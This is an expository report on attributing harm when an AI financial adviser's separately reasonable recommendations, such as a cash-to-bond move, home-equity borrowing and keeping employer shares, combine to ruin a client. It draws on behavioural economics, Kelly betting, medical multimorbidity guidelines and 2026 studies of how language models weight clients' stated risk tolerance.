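# Attributing harm when an AI adviser's recommendations are each defensible but jointly ruinous

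## The problem and the parties

An AI adviser is a computer system that people ask what to do with their money. Some are regulated services that run a portfolio by algorithm, and others are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual test of such a system is whether a competent adviser could have given a particular answer. This test misses cases where a client receives several recommendations, each of them reasonable, and loses far more from the combination than any one of them could have cost. Attributing the harm means tracing such a loss back to the advice and to the people and companies behind it. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from finance, where the rules and measurements are the most developed.

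Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a Gallup study, found that 18% of US adults who had looked for financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. In *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 16% of consumers reported using AI for personal finance. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

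### One client and three answers

Helen, an invented client, works for a listed engineering company that pays her partly in its own shares. She owns a house with a small mortgage and keeps her savings in an ordinary bank account. In the spring she asks a chatbot whether it makes sense to leave so much money there, and it recommends that she move the idle cash into a higher-yielding fund (recommendation A). Some months later she asks how people with a house and a good salary build wealth, and it recommends that she borrow cheaply against the home and invest the money in a broad share fund (B). Towards the end of the year she becomes free to sell some of her employer's shares. She asks whether she should, and it recommends that she keep them (C).

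A is easy to defend. Cash that earns almost nothing loses value to inflation, Helen has a steady income, and the fund holds corporate bonds whose prices move little in most years. A cautious reviewer would question B, and some planners would never recommend it, but there is a respectable case for it. Over a long period, shares can be expected to return more than the loan costs, Helen owes little compared with the value of her house, and her salary comfortably covers the repayments. C is defensible because a sale would bring a tax bill, the company is doing well, her shares in it are worth far less than her house, and she doesn't need to sell anything while her salary comes in. A reviewer who read any one of these conversations, knowing only what Helen had typed into it, could approve the recommendation.

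Then a recession comes. The engineering company loses orders and cuts staff, including Helen, and its share price drops. The fund she bought with borrowed money falls with the rest of the market, but she owes as much as before and has to make repayments every month. Her savings, which could once have supported her through a period without pay, are now in a bond fund that has also lost value, because investors doubt that companies will repay their debts in a recession. Helen has to sell something to pay the lender, and everything she could sell has lost value. If she is out of work long enough, she sells all of it near its lowest price, and after that she may lose the house.

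Without any one of the recommendations, the harm would have been milder. With the cash still in the bank, she could have met the repayments for months and waited for prices to recover. Without the loan, losing her job would have meant a bad year. If she had sold her employer's shares and kept the proceeds as cash, that money would not have lost value in the week her salary stopped. The defence of each recommendation relied on that salary, and none of the three defences took account of the other two.

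In this report, a *recommendation* is one piece of advice to one client to do or not do a particular thing, so C counts even though it told Helen to do nothing. Her *series* is all the recommendations she receives over a stated period. A recommendation is *individually defensible* if it meets the relevant standard when a reviewer judges it alone, on what the adviser could know at the time. In securities law, the core of that standard is suitability, which means that the advice fits the client's circumstances and aims. *Joint harm* is loss that recommendations cause together and that none would have caused to the same extent alone. *Ruin* is a loss the client cannot absorb or recover from.

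Whether a loss amounts to ruin depends on the client's *capacity for loss*, which is how much she can lose without serious damage to her way of life. Helen may truthfully call herself comfortable with risk, but that doesn't change her capacity for loss, which A and B had each reduced before she asked about the shares. There is some evidence that people with thin margins depend on AI more than others do. Gallup sorted its respondents by how well their finances support the life they want, and Kemp reports that 21% of the financially stressed guidance-seekers in the United States had used AI, against 15% of the "financially fulfilled". That gap is small, and feeling stressed is only a rough sign of low capacity for loss. The gap in human advice is much wider, with 14% of the stressed having worked with a professional adviser, against 60% of the fulfilled. Many of the clients who could least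 afford a bad combination of recommendations therefore have no planner who might notice it.

### Two ways for advice to combine

Helen's recommendations combined inside one household. Advice also combines across households, when many clients receive the same recommendation and act on it together.

Suppose a chatbot gives recommendation A to thousands of people and names the same bond fund each time. All of them have other cash and no debts, so nothing in any client's series is dangerous. When the fund dips, worried clients ask what to do, and the chatbot tells them all to sell. The fund then has to sell bonds quickly in a market with few buyers. The price drops much further than it would have if only a handful of clients had sold, and every client who held the fund is poorer because of what the chatbot told the others. An auditor could read each client's file and find no mistake, since the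 harm appears only when someone looks at the clients together.

An adviser can also fail in the opposite way, by harming each client through a separate series of recommendations. It might load a teacher with debt, tie up a shopkeeper's reserves in a property, and talk a nurse out of insurance. These clients get into financial trouble in different years and for different reasons. Their trades never coincide, so they don't move markets or harm other clients.

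The remedies differ as well. A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations might have noticed, when Helen asked about borrowing, that her savings were no longer in the bank, but this memory would not stop thousands of people from crowding into one fund. Spreading clients over many different funds would ease the crowding but leave Helen as exposed as before. Protecting each client can even conflict with preventing crowding. An *advice policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which an adviser turns a client's situation into recommendations, and a careful policy that treats similar clients alike may protect each of them while making their portfolios more similar. A town with fifty human advisers has something like fifty policies, each with its own blind spots, but it may have only one if everybody asks the same model.

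### Robo-advisers and language-model advisers

A *robo-adviser* is a regulated service that builds and rebalances portfolios by algorithm. The client fills in a questionnaire, typically about age, income, aims and attitude to risk. The software converts the answers into a risk score, matches the score to a mix of funds, and trades from time to time to keep the mix on target. The firm running the service is licensed to give advice. Morga (2026) reports in *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* that fewer than about two in ten Americans who sought financial guidance relied on a robo-adviser.

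Because the rules are fixed, two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, and an auditor can read the rules and see why. The questionnaire also limits the mistakes the service can make. A typical robo-adviser would never have told Helen to borrow against her house, because it only invests the money she hands over. But it could easily have invested that money unsuitably if the form did not ask about loans secured on her home.

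A *language-model adviser* is a language model, general-purpose or specialised, that people ask for advice. The client chooses the subject, the wording and how much to disclose, so two conversations with the same person may start from different facts. The model learns its policy in training, and nobody can read that policy directly. In the FCA survey, 61% of those who used AI for a personal finance task asked it to suggest what to do based on information they supplied. Only 24% uploaded documents such as bank statements, and 14% gave the AI continuing access to their data or accounts. Most suggestions therefore rest on whatever the client thought to mention.

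The companies are trying to widen that view. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers link their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, which can then draw on their balances, transactions, investments and debts. ChatGPT can also save facts that a bank wouldn't have, such as a loan from the user's parents. OpenAI contrasts this with "treating each question in isolation", which fairly describes what happened to Helen. Anthropic followed in November with a similar feature for Claude that covers up to two years of transactions (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*).

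Linked accounts make it possible for a model to consider A when it answers B, but only testing can show whether it does. The information also has gaps. OpenAI warns in its help pages that missing accounts or incomplete syncing can distort what a user sees, and that credit information comes from the latest credit report, so recent changes may not show. Temporary chats in ChatGPT do not use linked accounts. A bank feed also would not have shown that Helen's employer was running short of orders.

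The CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, goes further in its notice of Morga's article. It holds that AI cannot meet a planner's fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the client's best interests, because it lacks a complete understanding of the person's situation. The board speaks for planners, who compete with AI advisers, and its reason is weak, since a planner who sees a client once a year does not have a complete understanding either. The duty itself is the better argument, because it requires a planner to find out about the loan, whereas a chatbot without that duty can answer the question as it stands.

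Most language-model advisers are in that position. In the United Kingdom, the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably need its permission. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* explains this and reports that 44% of the younger investors surveyed wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Fatchett questions where the FCA has drawn the line in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, pointing out that the regulator itself acknowledges that people use these systems to make investment decisions, and arguing that its conclusion that they are not receiving regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". If Fatchett is right, much of the present difference between the two kinds of adviser comes from enforcement and could disappear without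 any change in the technology.

### Who is involved

The problem involves five parties. The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* offers it to the *client*. A *licensed adviser* is a person or firm that has legal permission to give financial advice and the duties that come with it. The *supervisor* is the public authority that grants that permission and enforces those duties. In the United Kingdom this is the FCA, and in the United States it is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for larger investment advisers.

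One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and deploys it, and tells users that its finance feature does not replace professional advice. In other cases, the roles are split between companies. Era, a personal finance company, offers a connector that lets people use its service from inside Claude. Anthropic develops the model and supplies the interface, while an SEC-registered subsidiary of Era is the adviser of record for customers on Era's paid tiers. Era states that regulatory responsibility for the advice "sits with Era, not with the AI". This is Era's own account, which a dispute would test, but it identifies a responsible party. Helen's case would have been harder if she had taken A from a general chatbot, B from a lender's assistant and C from a service like Era's. No adviser would then have given her the whole series, and perhaps none would have known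 that it existed.

Helen, the client, has to move the money herself, because Claude's finance feature is read-only, Keverenge notes, and ChatGPT's cannot make changes to accounts. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) anticipates systems that carry out such decisions within agreed limits. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, 25% had used AI for their finances in some way, but only 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned.

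In the FCA survey, 78% of British consumers who had used AI when shopping for investments compared its advice with other information. Checking like this would catch an invented fund or a wrong tax rate. It would not have protected Helen, because if she had looked up each recommendation on the day she received it, she would have found plenty of respectable articles in favour of it.

### Cause, fault and payment

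When Helen complains, she will probably ask whose fault it is. That involves three questions, and evidence that answers one may be useless for the others.

One question is what caused the loss. This is a question of fact, and we can approach it by asking whether the loss would still have happened if something had been different. By that test, Helen's loss had many causes, including the recession, the redundancy, each of the three recommendations and her own decision to follow them. People are not well placed to make this comparison for themselves. *When managing your money* (PBS News, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from a chatbot. The survey records what respondents believe caused their losses, but it can't show what they would have lost by following a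 newspaper or a relative instead, and for most people losing $100 is far from ruinous.

Being at fault is different from causing a loss. Somebody is at fault if they fell short of a standard they owed, judged on what they knew or should have known at the time. An adviser can cause a loss without fault by giving careful advice just before a crash that nobody could have foreseen. But an adviser that recommends borrowing against the house without asking about income is at fault even if the market doubles and the client loses nothing.

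Helen's case is hard because the fault, if any, doesn't seem to lie in any one answer. The adviser's defender will argue that three answers that each met the standard cannot together breach it, that Helen chose what to ask, and that she knew about her own loan. A critic can reply that each answer met the standard only on a condition. Borrowing was reasonable for someone with savings to fall back on, but recommendation A had already put Helen's savings at risk by the time she asked about borrowing. This reply seems stronger than the defence if the adviser made recommendation A itself or could see her accounts. It is weaker if A came from elsewhere and Helen never mentioned it. Any fault must then lie in the adviser's failure to ask, and how much it must ask depends on what kind of adviser the law considers it to be.

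Who must pay depends on rules that don't always follow cause or fault. A compensation scheme may use money from firms that did nothing wrong to pay a client because the firm that wronged her has gone bankrupt. A contract may limit what a company owes even when the company has plainly made a mistake. In the United Kingdom, users of general-purpose chatbots currently have no formal route to redress like the one customers of a regulated adviser have, and only 40% of consumers in the FCA survey knew this. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one protection that does not exist, such as a right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. If Helen lives in Britain and took all three recommendations from such a chatbot, she would have to find grounds for a claim in the ordinary courts or bear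 the loss herself, even if she could clearly show that the advice had caused it.

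## How sound recommendations to one client add up to ruin

Helen's three recommendations failed together because they all relied on the same salary. Defensible advice to a single client can also add up to ruin in other ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

### One limit, checked five times

Suppose an adviser follows a rule that no investment may put more than 20% of a client's wealth at risk. In five conversations over a year, a client with £100,000 asks about putting £10,000 each into a hotel company, a regional airline, a cruise line's bonds, a holiday let and a firm that caters for airports. Any of them could become worthless, so each puts 10% of his wealth at risk, which is within the 20% limit. Then an epidemic stops people from travelling, all five fail, and he loses 50% of his wealth.

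How likely this is depends on correlation, the degree to which the losses move together. Suppose each investment has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the client will lose more than 20% of his wealth in about one year in 860, and all five investments will fail in about one year in three million. If a single event causes all the failures, he will lose half his wealth in one year in twenty. The average loss is £2,500 a year in both cases, so a reviewer who looked only at averages would see no difference.

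A running total would have stopped the adviser at the third investment, because the first two had already used up the limit. But a running total is a crude check, because it treats independent risks as if they always struck together. A better check requires the adviser to know what could make each investment fail, and labels are a poor guide to that. The client held shares, bonds and property, which looks like a sensible spread. Someone who judges each choice separately ignores every correlation between them. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that, unless she is indifferent to risk, some series of choices will lead her to a combination that is plainly worse than another she could have had.

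### Choices judged one at a time

Judging decisions separately can do damage even when their risks are unrelated. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the first, 84% chose the sure gain, and in the second, 87% chose the gamble. The 73% who made both of these choices accepted a combined 25% chance of winning $240 and 75% chance of losing $760.

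The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The odds are the same, and both outcomes are $10 better. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations with the totals already calculated, all of them chose the better one.

The two gambles are the same, except that the second starts $1,000 lower. The sure gain is worth $10 less than the average result of gambling, which is a reasonable price for certainty. In the other decision, the average loss is $750 either way, so taking a chance on losing nothing costs nothing on average. An adviser could therefore defend each choice, but together they meant that most of the students paid $10 to avoid a risk and then took on an identical risk for no reward. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to be cautious with gains and to take chances when they might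 avoid a loss.

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in London, with amounts in pounds that were a hundred times smaller. Of the 53 participants who played for real money, 28% chose the inferior pair. Among people who made hypothetical choices, 34% did so at the small stakes and 54% at stakes a hundred times larger. In a survey of US households, the figure was 66%. When the researchers presented the four possible combinations as a single choice, nobody in the laboratory and only 6% in the survey picked the inferior one. They estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions separately, which assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. In another of their examples, 29% still chose the inferior pair when they saw the combinations, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

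A $10 loss is not ruinous, and fewer people made the mistake with real money. But the size of the mistake depends on how much a person's attitude to the same risk changes with their circumstances. Someone who would pay £500 to avoid a gamble in a good year, and nothing to avoid it in a bad one, can needlessly lose almost £500 in two choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that people are safe from this mistake only if they would pay the same to avoid a given gamble however rich or poor they were, and few economists think that describes most of us. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the analysis to people who consider some of their decisions together and others separately. Considering more decisions together makes inferior combinations easier to avoid, but an adviser who reviews all of a client's investments together and treats the mortgage separately has only partly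 solved the problem.

Advice can produce the same pattern if it changes with the framing of the question. A client who asks how to protect a gain in a good month, and how to win back a loss in a bad one, may get a cautious answer and then a risky one. Language models are susceptible to this. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) found that all six models chose the safe option less often, by 27 to 79 percentage points, when the question was worded in terms of losses.

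### Good bets that compound badly

Some recommendations look good every time and still impoverish a client who keeps following them. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) uses a coin toss to explain how. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. The expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their chances, is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% per round. A recommendation to toss again therefore passes a single-step check of expected value every time.

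If a player stakes everything on each toss, her results multiply, so one head and one tail leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money, a loss of 10%. After 20 rounds the median player, with ten of each, has 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 of what she started with, and about three-quarters of players have lost money. The average across all players is still 2.65 times the starting amount, because the luckiest 2%, who throw at least 15 heads, finish with 34 times their money or more. A company that judged its adviser by its clients' average return would therefore rate this advice highly.

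The trouble is the size of the stake. The Kelly rule, which dates from 1956, is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so this fraction also gives the fastest growth in the long run. With a fraction *f* at stake, each toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1 + 0.5*f* or by 1 − 0.4*f*, and the growth rate per round is

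½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*).

This is highest when *f* is 0.25. A head then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a tail by 0.9, so one of each multiplies it by 1.0125, and the median player grows richer. After 20 rounds, the results as multiples of starting wealth are:

| Share of wealth staked each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending with less than half |
|---|---|---|---|
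| 25% | 1.28 | 1.13 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 75% | 2.09 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 100% | 2.65 | 0.35 | 59% |

An adviser who maximises expected wealth will recommend the bottom row. Nobody in this game reaches zero, since a 40% loss always leaves something, but a client who cannot afford to lose half her wealth would more likely than not be ruined. Peters and Adamou draw the broader conclusion that the standard economic theory of choice under risk rests on a mistake, but the example doesn't depend on it. As they also show, a person who follows the standard theory will choose the growth-maximising stake in a game like this one if the value she puts on money rises with its logarithm.

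The Kelly stake is only as reliable as the odds used to calculate it. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, deliberately staked less than the rule prescribed because his estimates might be wrong, according to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's test, every language model lost money on average over a simulated season of football betting. The room for error may also be smaller than the table suggests. In an example in *Betting Around the Clock* (2026), the Kelly stake is 6% of wealth, and growth falls to zero at a stake of about 12% under the usual assumptions, but at about 8% under a model that allows for more extreme price movements. A 10% stake would therefore increase a client's wealth under the usual assumptions but reduce it under the other model.

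People can know that a bet is favourable and still stake too much on it. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) reports an experiment in which 61 finance students and young investment professionals bet on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time, and 28% of them went bust. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, by which the stake for an even-money bet at those odds is 20% of the bankroll. The participants' stakes averaged 15%, but they bet too little and then too much.

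### Drift

A retired client has £300,000 and draws £12,000 a year. If the investments only keep up with inflation, the money will last 25 years. After a year, she asks whether she could spend a little more, and the adviser agrees to 10%. She asks again each year, and the adviser agrees to another 10%. Each increase is modest compared with the previous year's spending, her spending is not extravagant, and there is plenty left in the account. By the ninth year she is drawing about £25,700, more than twice the original amount. If the increases continue, the money runs out in the fourteenth year.

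The adviser never recommended that the client double her spending. It compared each year's spending with the previous year's, so the baseline rose as her spending did. Trading costs can add up in the same way when each trade is cheap, and the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has a similar structure.

Comparing the client's position with where she began is the obvious remedy, but it can make risky bets more attractive when she is behind. Tversky and Kahneman describe a racegoer who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If he measures from where he stands now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If he measures from the start of the day, the bet is a chance to break even, and he may accept a gamble he would normally refuse. They note that long shots are most popular on the last race of the day. Some language models seem to have the same weakness.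 The small model in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) went bankrupt in 5% of games when it set its wager once and in 85% when it could revise the wager each round, even though it then staked less per round.

So the adviser protects the retired client by measuring against a plan or a ceiling that they agreed on in advance. An adviser who measures only from the starting balance might respond to a bad year by recommending more risk to win the money back.

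### Recommendations that interact

With the five travel investments, the joint loss was the sum of the separate losses. Recommendations can also interact, and together cause harm that none would cause alone. Take a couple who each earn £3,000 a month and together spend £2,500. The husband asks whether he still needs insurance against being too ill to work, and the adviser recommends cancelling it because his wife's salary would cover their spending. Later he asks whether she could afford to leave her job and start a business. The adviser recommends that she go ahead because his salary is steady.

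If he falls ill for a year and they have followed only the first recommendation, her salary pays for everything. If they have followed only the second, the insurance pays, assuming it covers their spending. If they have followed both and the business earns nothing yet, they are £30,000 short, because each recommendation removed what made the other safe.

Doctors have studied this problem for longer than financial advisers have, because many patients have several diseases and most guidelines cover only one. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoporosis, arthritis and chronic lung disease, and applied the guideline for each disease, choosing the simplest and cheapest treatment wherever they had a choice. She would have had to take 12 medicines in 19 doses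 a day, at a cost of $406 a month, and do 14 other tasks, such as exercises and diets.

Some of the recommendations worked against each other. The painkiller for her arthritis could raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic that was meant to lower it, and taking it with aspirin increased the risk of bleeding. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline warned some patients with nerve damage in their feet against it. None of the nine guidelines the researchers reviewed discussed the total burden of treatment. The researchers were especially worried about schemes that pay doctors for meeting single-disease standards, which could reward a doctor for following every recommendation for this woman. A financial firm that scores each of its adviser's answers separately would create much the same incentive.

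Her regimen also combined a diuretic, an anti-inflammatory painkiller and a blood-pressure drug that acts on the kidney's own control of pressure. Doctors call this combination the triple whammy. The kidney filters blood under pressure. The diuretic reduces the volume of fluid, the blood-pressure drug widens the vessel that leads out of the filter, and the painkiller stops the vessel that leads in from widening to compensate. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* (Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues, 2025) reports on 41,904 Japanese patients who were already taking the other two drugs when they started the painkiller. These patients developed sudden kidney injury at 20.0 cases per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 9.6 among patients on the two drugs alone. Most took all three drugs for only a few days, and 54 of the 41,904 were injured. The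 doubling agrees with a meta-analysis of over two million people cited in *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan*.

A newer study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026), complicates this account. It compared periods on and off the drugs within the same 92,880 patients. The risk was no higher on all three drugs than on just the diuretic and the painkiller, so the blood-pressure drug seems to have added little. Adding a powerful "loop" diuretic to the other two drugs was associated with about 14 times the risk, but adding the milder thiazide type, which Boyd's patient took, was associated with an increase of only 38%. Patients may start loop diuretics because they are already getting worse, which would exaggerate that difference. Even so, the number of risky drugs in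 a combination is evidently a poor measure of its danger, and a reviewer who blamed all three drugs equally would probably be wrong.

Guidelines have improved slowly since 2005. Several now deal with patients who have many diseases or take many medicines, according to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline-driven phenomenon?*, a report by an international working group that Boyd first chaired. But in *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, Tseng, Brar and colleagues (2025) examined 2,509 recommendations in Canadian guidelines from 2012 to 2018 and found that 72% still addressed a single disease. *Clinical decision-making and care pathways for people with multiple long-term conditions* reports that researchers in Britain also arrived at harmful results when they strictly applied five national guidelines to two hypothetical patients.

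The working group faces thousands of possible combinations of diseases, and nobody can write a rule for each. Twelve medicines make 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. A financial adviser has the same problem, and it grows with every recommendation the client follows.

One recommendation can also cause the problem that prompts the next. In a prescribing cascade, a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new disease and prescribes another drug to treat it. *Prescribing Cascade as a Therapeutic Error* lists making decisions about each disease separately among the errors to avoid. Similarly, a financial adviser might recommend a second loan to a client who is struggling to repay the first, without checking whether earlier advice led to the first loan.

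### What the adviser has to know

An adviser can prevent much of this without any memory, if it has complete information about the client's present position. To apply the 20% limit properly, it needs a list of the client's investments and some idea of what could make each one fail. To size a repeated bet, it needs the odds, the client's total wealth and the information that she plans to keep betting. Her past wins and losses matter only as evidence about the odds, because the Kelly fraction applies to her current wealth. Similarly, a pharmacist with a full list of a patient's medicines can spot a dangerous pair without knowing who prescribed them or when.

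Drift is harder to detect from current information alone. In the ninth year, the retired client's statement shows a withdrawal of £25,700 but doesn't show that she started at £12,000, so a model without memory between sessions cannot detect the increase. It could still detect that her withdrawals are too high, at about 16% of her remaining money, but only if it compares them with a fixed ceiling rather than with last year's figure.

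The reasons for earlier recommendations also disappear. Linked bank accounts might show that the husband no longer pays for insurance, but not that he cancelled it because of his wife's salary. Nor do they show recommendations the client has not yet acted on, or recommendations to do nothing, such as the one to Helen to keep her employer's shares. When a client brings the two halves of a decision to separate sessions, a model without memory may advise on each without any information about the other. If it also lacks access to accounts, it cannot detect a breached limit or a dangerous interaction across sessions unless the client mentions the other half, either unprompted or when asked.

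People can still choose badly when they have all the information. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey, people had to read both decisions before they could answer either, and two-thirds still chose the inferior pair. Tversky and Kahneman thought that real problems, such as choosing a portfolio, would be too complex for people to combine "without computational aids". An AI adviser is such an aid and can easily add up four combinations, but it has to do so before it recommends anything.

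## What tests of language models show about advice to one client

In 2026, researchers tested whether language models' advice depends on only one of a client's details, in which case having the full details would be of little use. They changed single details in the client's profile, and simulated people who follow a model's advice all their lives.

### Willingness and capacity

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, by having each build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a list of 20 products. The client profiles gave age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline, stated tolerance for risk and several other facts. Many of these are correlated in real life, but Ross and Lo made them vary almost independently so that they could separate the influence of each. Older clients, for instance, were no richer than younger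 ones.

They did this by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts a language model's allocations from the client's profile, and calculating each fact's share of the predictive weight. Squaring the shares and adding them up gives a measure of concentration,

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²,

which is 1 if a single fact decides everything and 1/*k* if *k* facts count equally. In GPT-4o's allocations to shares, the client's stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight. That alone contributes 0.778 to a total of 0.780, so everything else hardly counted. The newer models were less extreme. Stated tolerance had 55% of the weight in GPT-5.4's allocations to shares, and the most important fact for its cash holdings was how much the client already had in liquid assets.

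A client's stated tolerance measures how much risk she is willing to take. Her capacity for loss depends on her savings, debts, income and time to recover, which had little influence on how much GPT-4o put into shares. It would have put similar amounts into shares for two clients who called themselves aggressive, even if one had ample reserves and the other had large debts. Ross and Lo note that suitability standards require an adviser to assess both willingness and capacity, and they conclude that the models base their advice almost entirely on willingness. That conclusion fits GPT-4o but overstates the case against GPT-5.4.

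Fieberg and colleagues, whom Ross and Lo cite, found the same pattern in a wider range of models and considered it broadly appropriate. The weights are also averages over all the clients, so they can't show that the most vulnerable clients got bad portfolios. A model that followed stated tolerance for most people, but overrode it for the few with heavy debts and no savings, would still have highly concentrated weights, and it might be a good adviser.

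GPT-4o does connect wealth with risk when it is told nothing else about the investor. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had it answer a broker's risk questionnaire 100 times in the role of an investor. Its average risk score was 13 when they described the investor only as having below-average wealth, and 30 when they specified only above-average wealth. So in Ross and Lo's test, the client's own statement probably overrode what the model would otherwise have inferred from her finances. With no description at all, GPT-4o averaged about 25, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 averaged about 20. All three models are old, but the result suggests that when a client says nothing about risk, the risk level assumed for her depends on which model she asks.

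Ross and Lo also measured how much clients' portfolios overlapped. For each pair of clients, they compared the weights in every product and divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones, so identical portfolios score 1 and portfolios with nothing in common score 0. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36, roughly what two clients would score if they had half their money in the same products. This overlap can matter for markets, but for a single client it mainly indicates how little her own details changed the result.

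Web search did not solve the problem. When Ross and Lo made searching optional, the models almost never did it. When searching was required, the portfolios became more diversified, but GPT-5.4's average overlap rose to 0.43. The weight of stated tolerance in share allocations fell slightly for GPT-5.4, from 55% to 51%, and rose for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, from 54% to 63%. This is unsurprising, since the models were told to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, not information about the client.

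### The same client on two days

If one answer largely determines the advice, a change in that answer can change the advice. In the US Survey of Consumer Finances, the same people were asked in 2007 and 2009 which of four statements, ranging from none to substantial, described how much financial risk they were willing to take. In 2009, 41% chose a different statement. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what percentage of their financial assets 800 of these households should have in shares. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept every other fact the same.

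The recommended percentage moved by an average of between 10.5 points (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 16.3 points (Mistral Large 4), including households that gave the same answer twice. Among households that changed their answer, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the movement. The advice moved about twice as much for clients under 40 as for those over 60, partly because the younger clients changed their answers more often and partly because the models limited the percentage they recommended to older clients, whatever those clients said.

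The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, and some people had presumably changed their minds for good reasons. But answers shifted about as much, by 11 to 18 points, in a second group that answered a similar question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

Some movement is right, because an answer does carry information about the client's attitude. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer *x* as the client's true attitude plus random error. Her age, education, income and wealth predict an answer *m*, and the best estimate of her attitude lies somewhere between that prediction and what she said:

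estimate = *m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ, the correlation between people's two answers, is 0.47, and it serves as the share of the variation in answers that reflects real attitudes. R², the share that people's circumstances predict, is 0.21. Of the remaining 0.79, 0.26 (0.47 − 0.21) reflects attitude and the rest is error, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or about a third. If a client's circumstances suggest a 2 on the four-point scale and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33.

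An adviser who accepted this reasoning would respond to a one-level change in the client's answer about a third as strongly as they would if the answers were perfect. To test how the models treat a perfect answer, the researchers told them that answers to this question were very reliable. Five of the seven responded to the client's answer almost exactly as strongly as before, which suggests that they had already been treating it as accurate. On that basis, the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the answers' reliability justifies.

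This last figure is less secure than the swings. A model might have ignored the message about reliability, in which case the benchmark is too strict. If more of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were genuine, the answers are more reliable than 0.47 implies. At a reliability of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. Bakshi and colleagues also stress that they observed recommendations, not harm. They don't claim to know the right allocation for any household, and they don't claim that the models advise worse than people do.

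Harm could still come from a series of such recommendations. Ross and Lo note that investors overestimate their tolerance for risk in rising markets and underestimate it after losses. A client who asks every year and follows the advice might buy shares after they have become expensive and sell them after they have fallen, even though each recommendation matched what she said that day. Switching chatbots could add to the inconsistency. Quartz (2026) reported a study in which seven chatbots gave inconsistent recommendations on emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and portfolios.

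Warning the models that the client's answer is unreliable reduced the swings for most of them, but it also raised the average shareholding they advised for clients who had refused to take any risk from 4% to 22%. Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, the researchers changed the answer by one level for every household, which moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the movement fell to 1.9 points. When she said the change was deliberate, the models responded fully to it. Real clients will be less clear, and because the researchers supplied the question, the test doesn't show that a model would ask unprompted.

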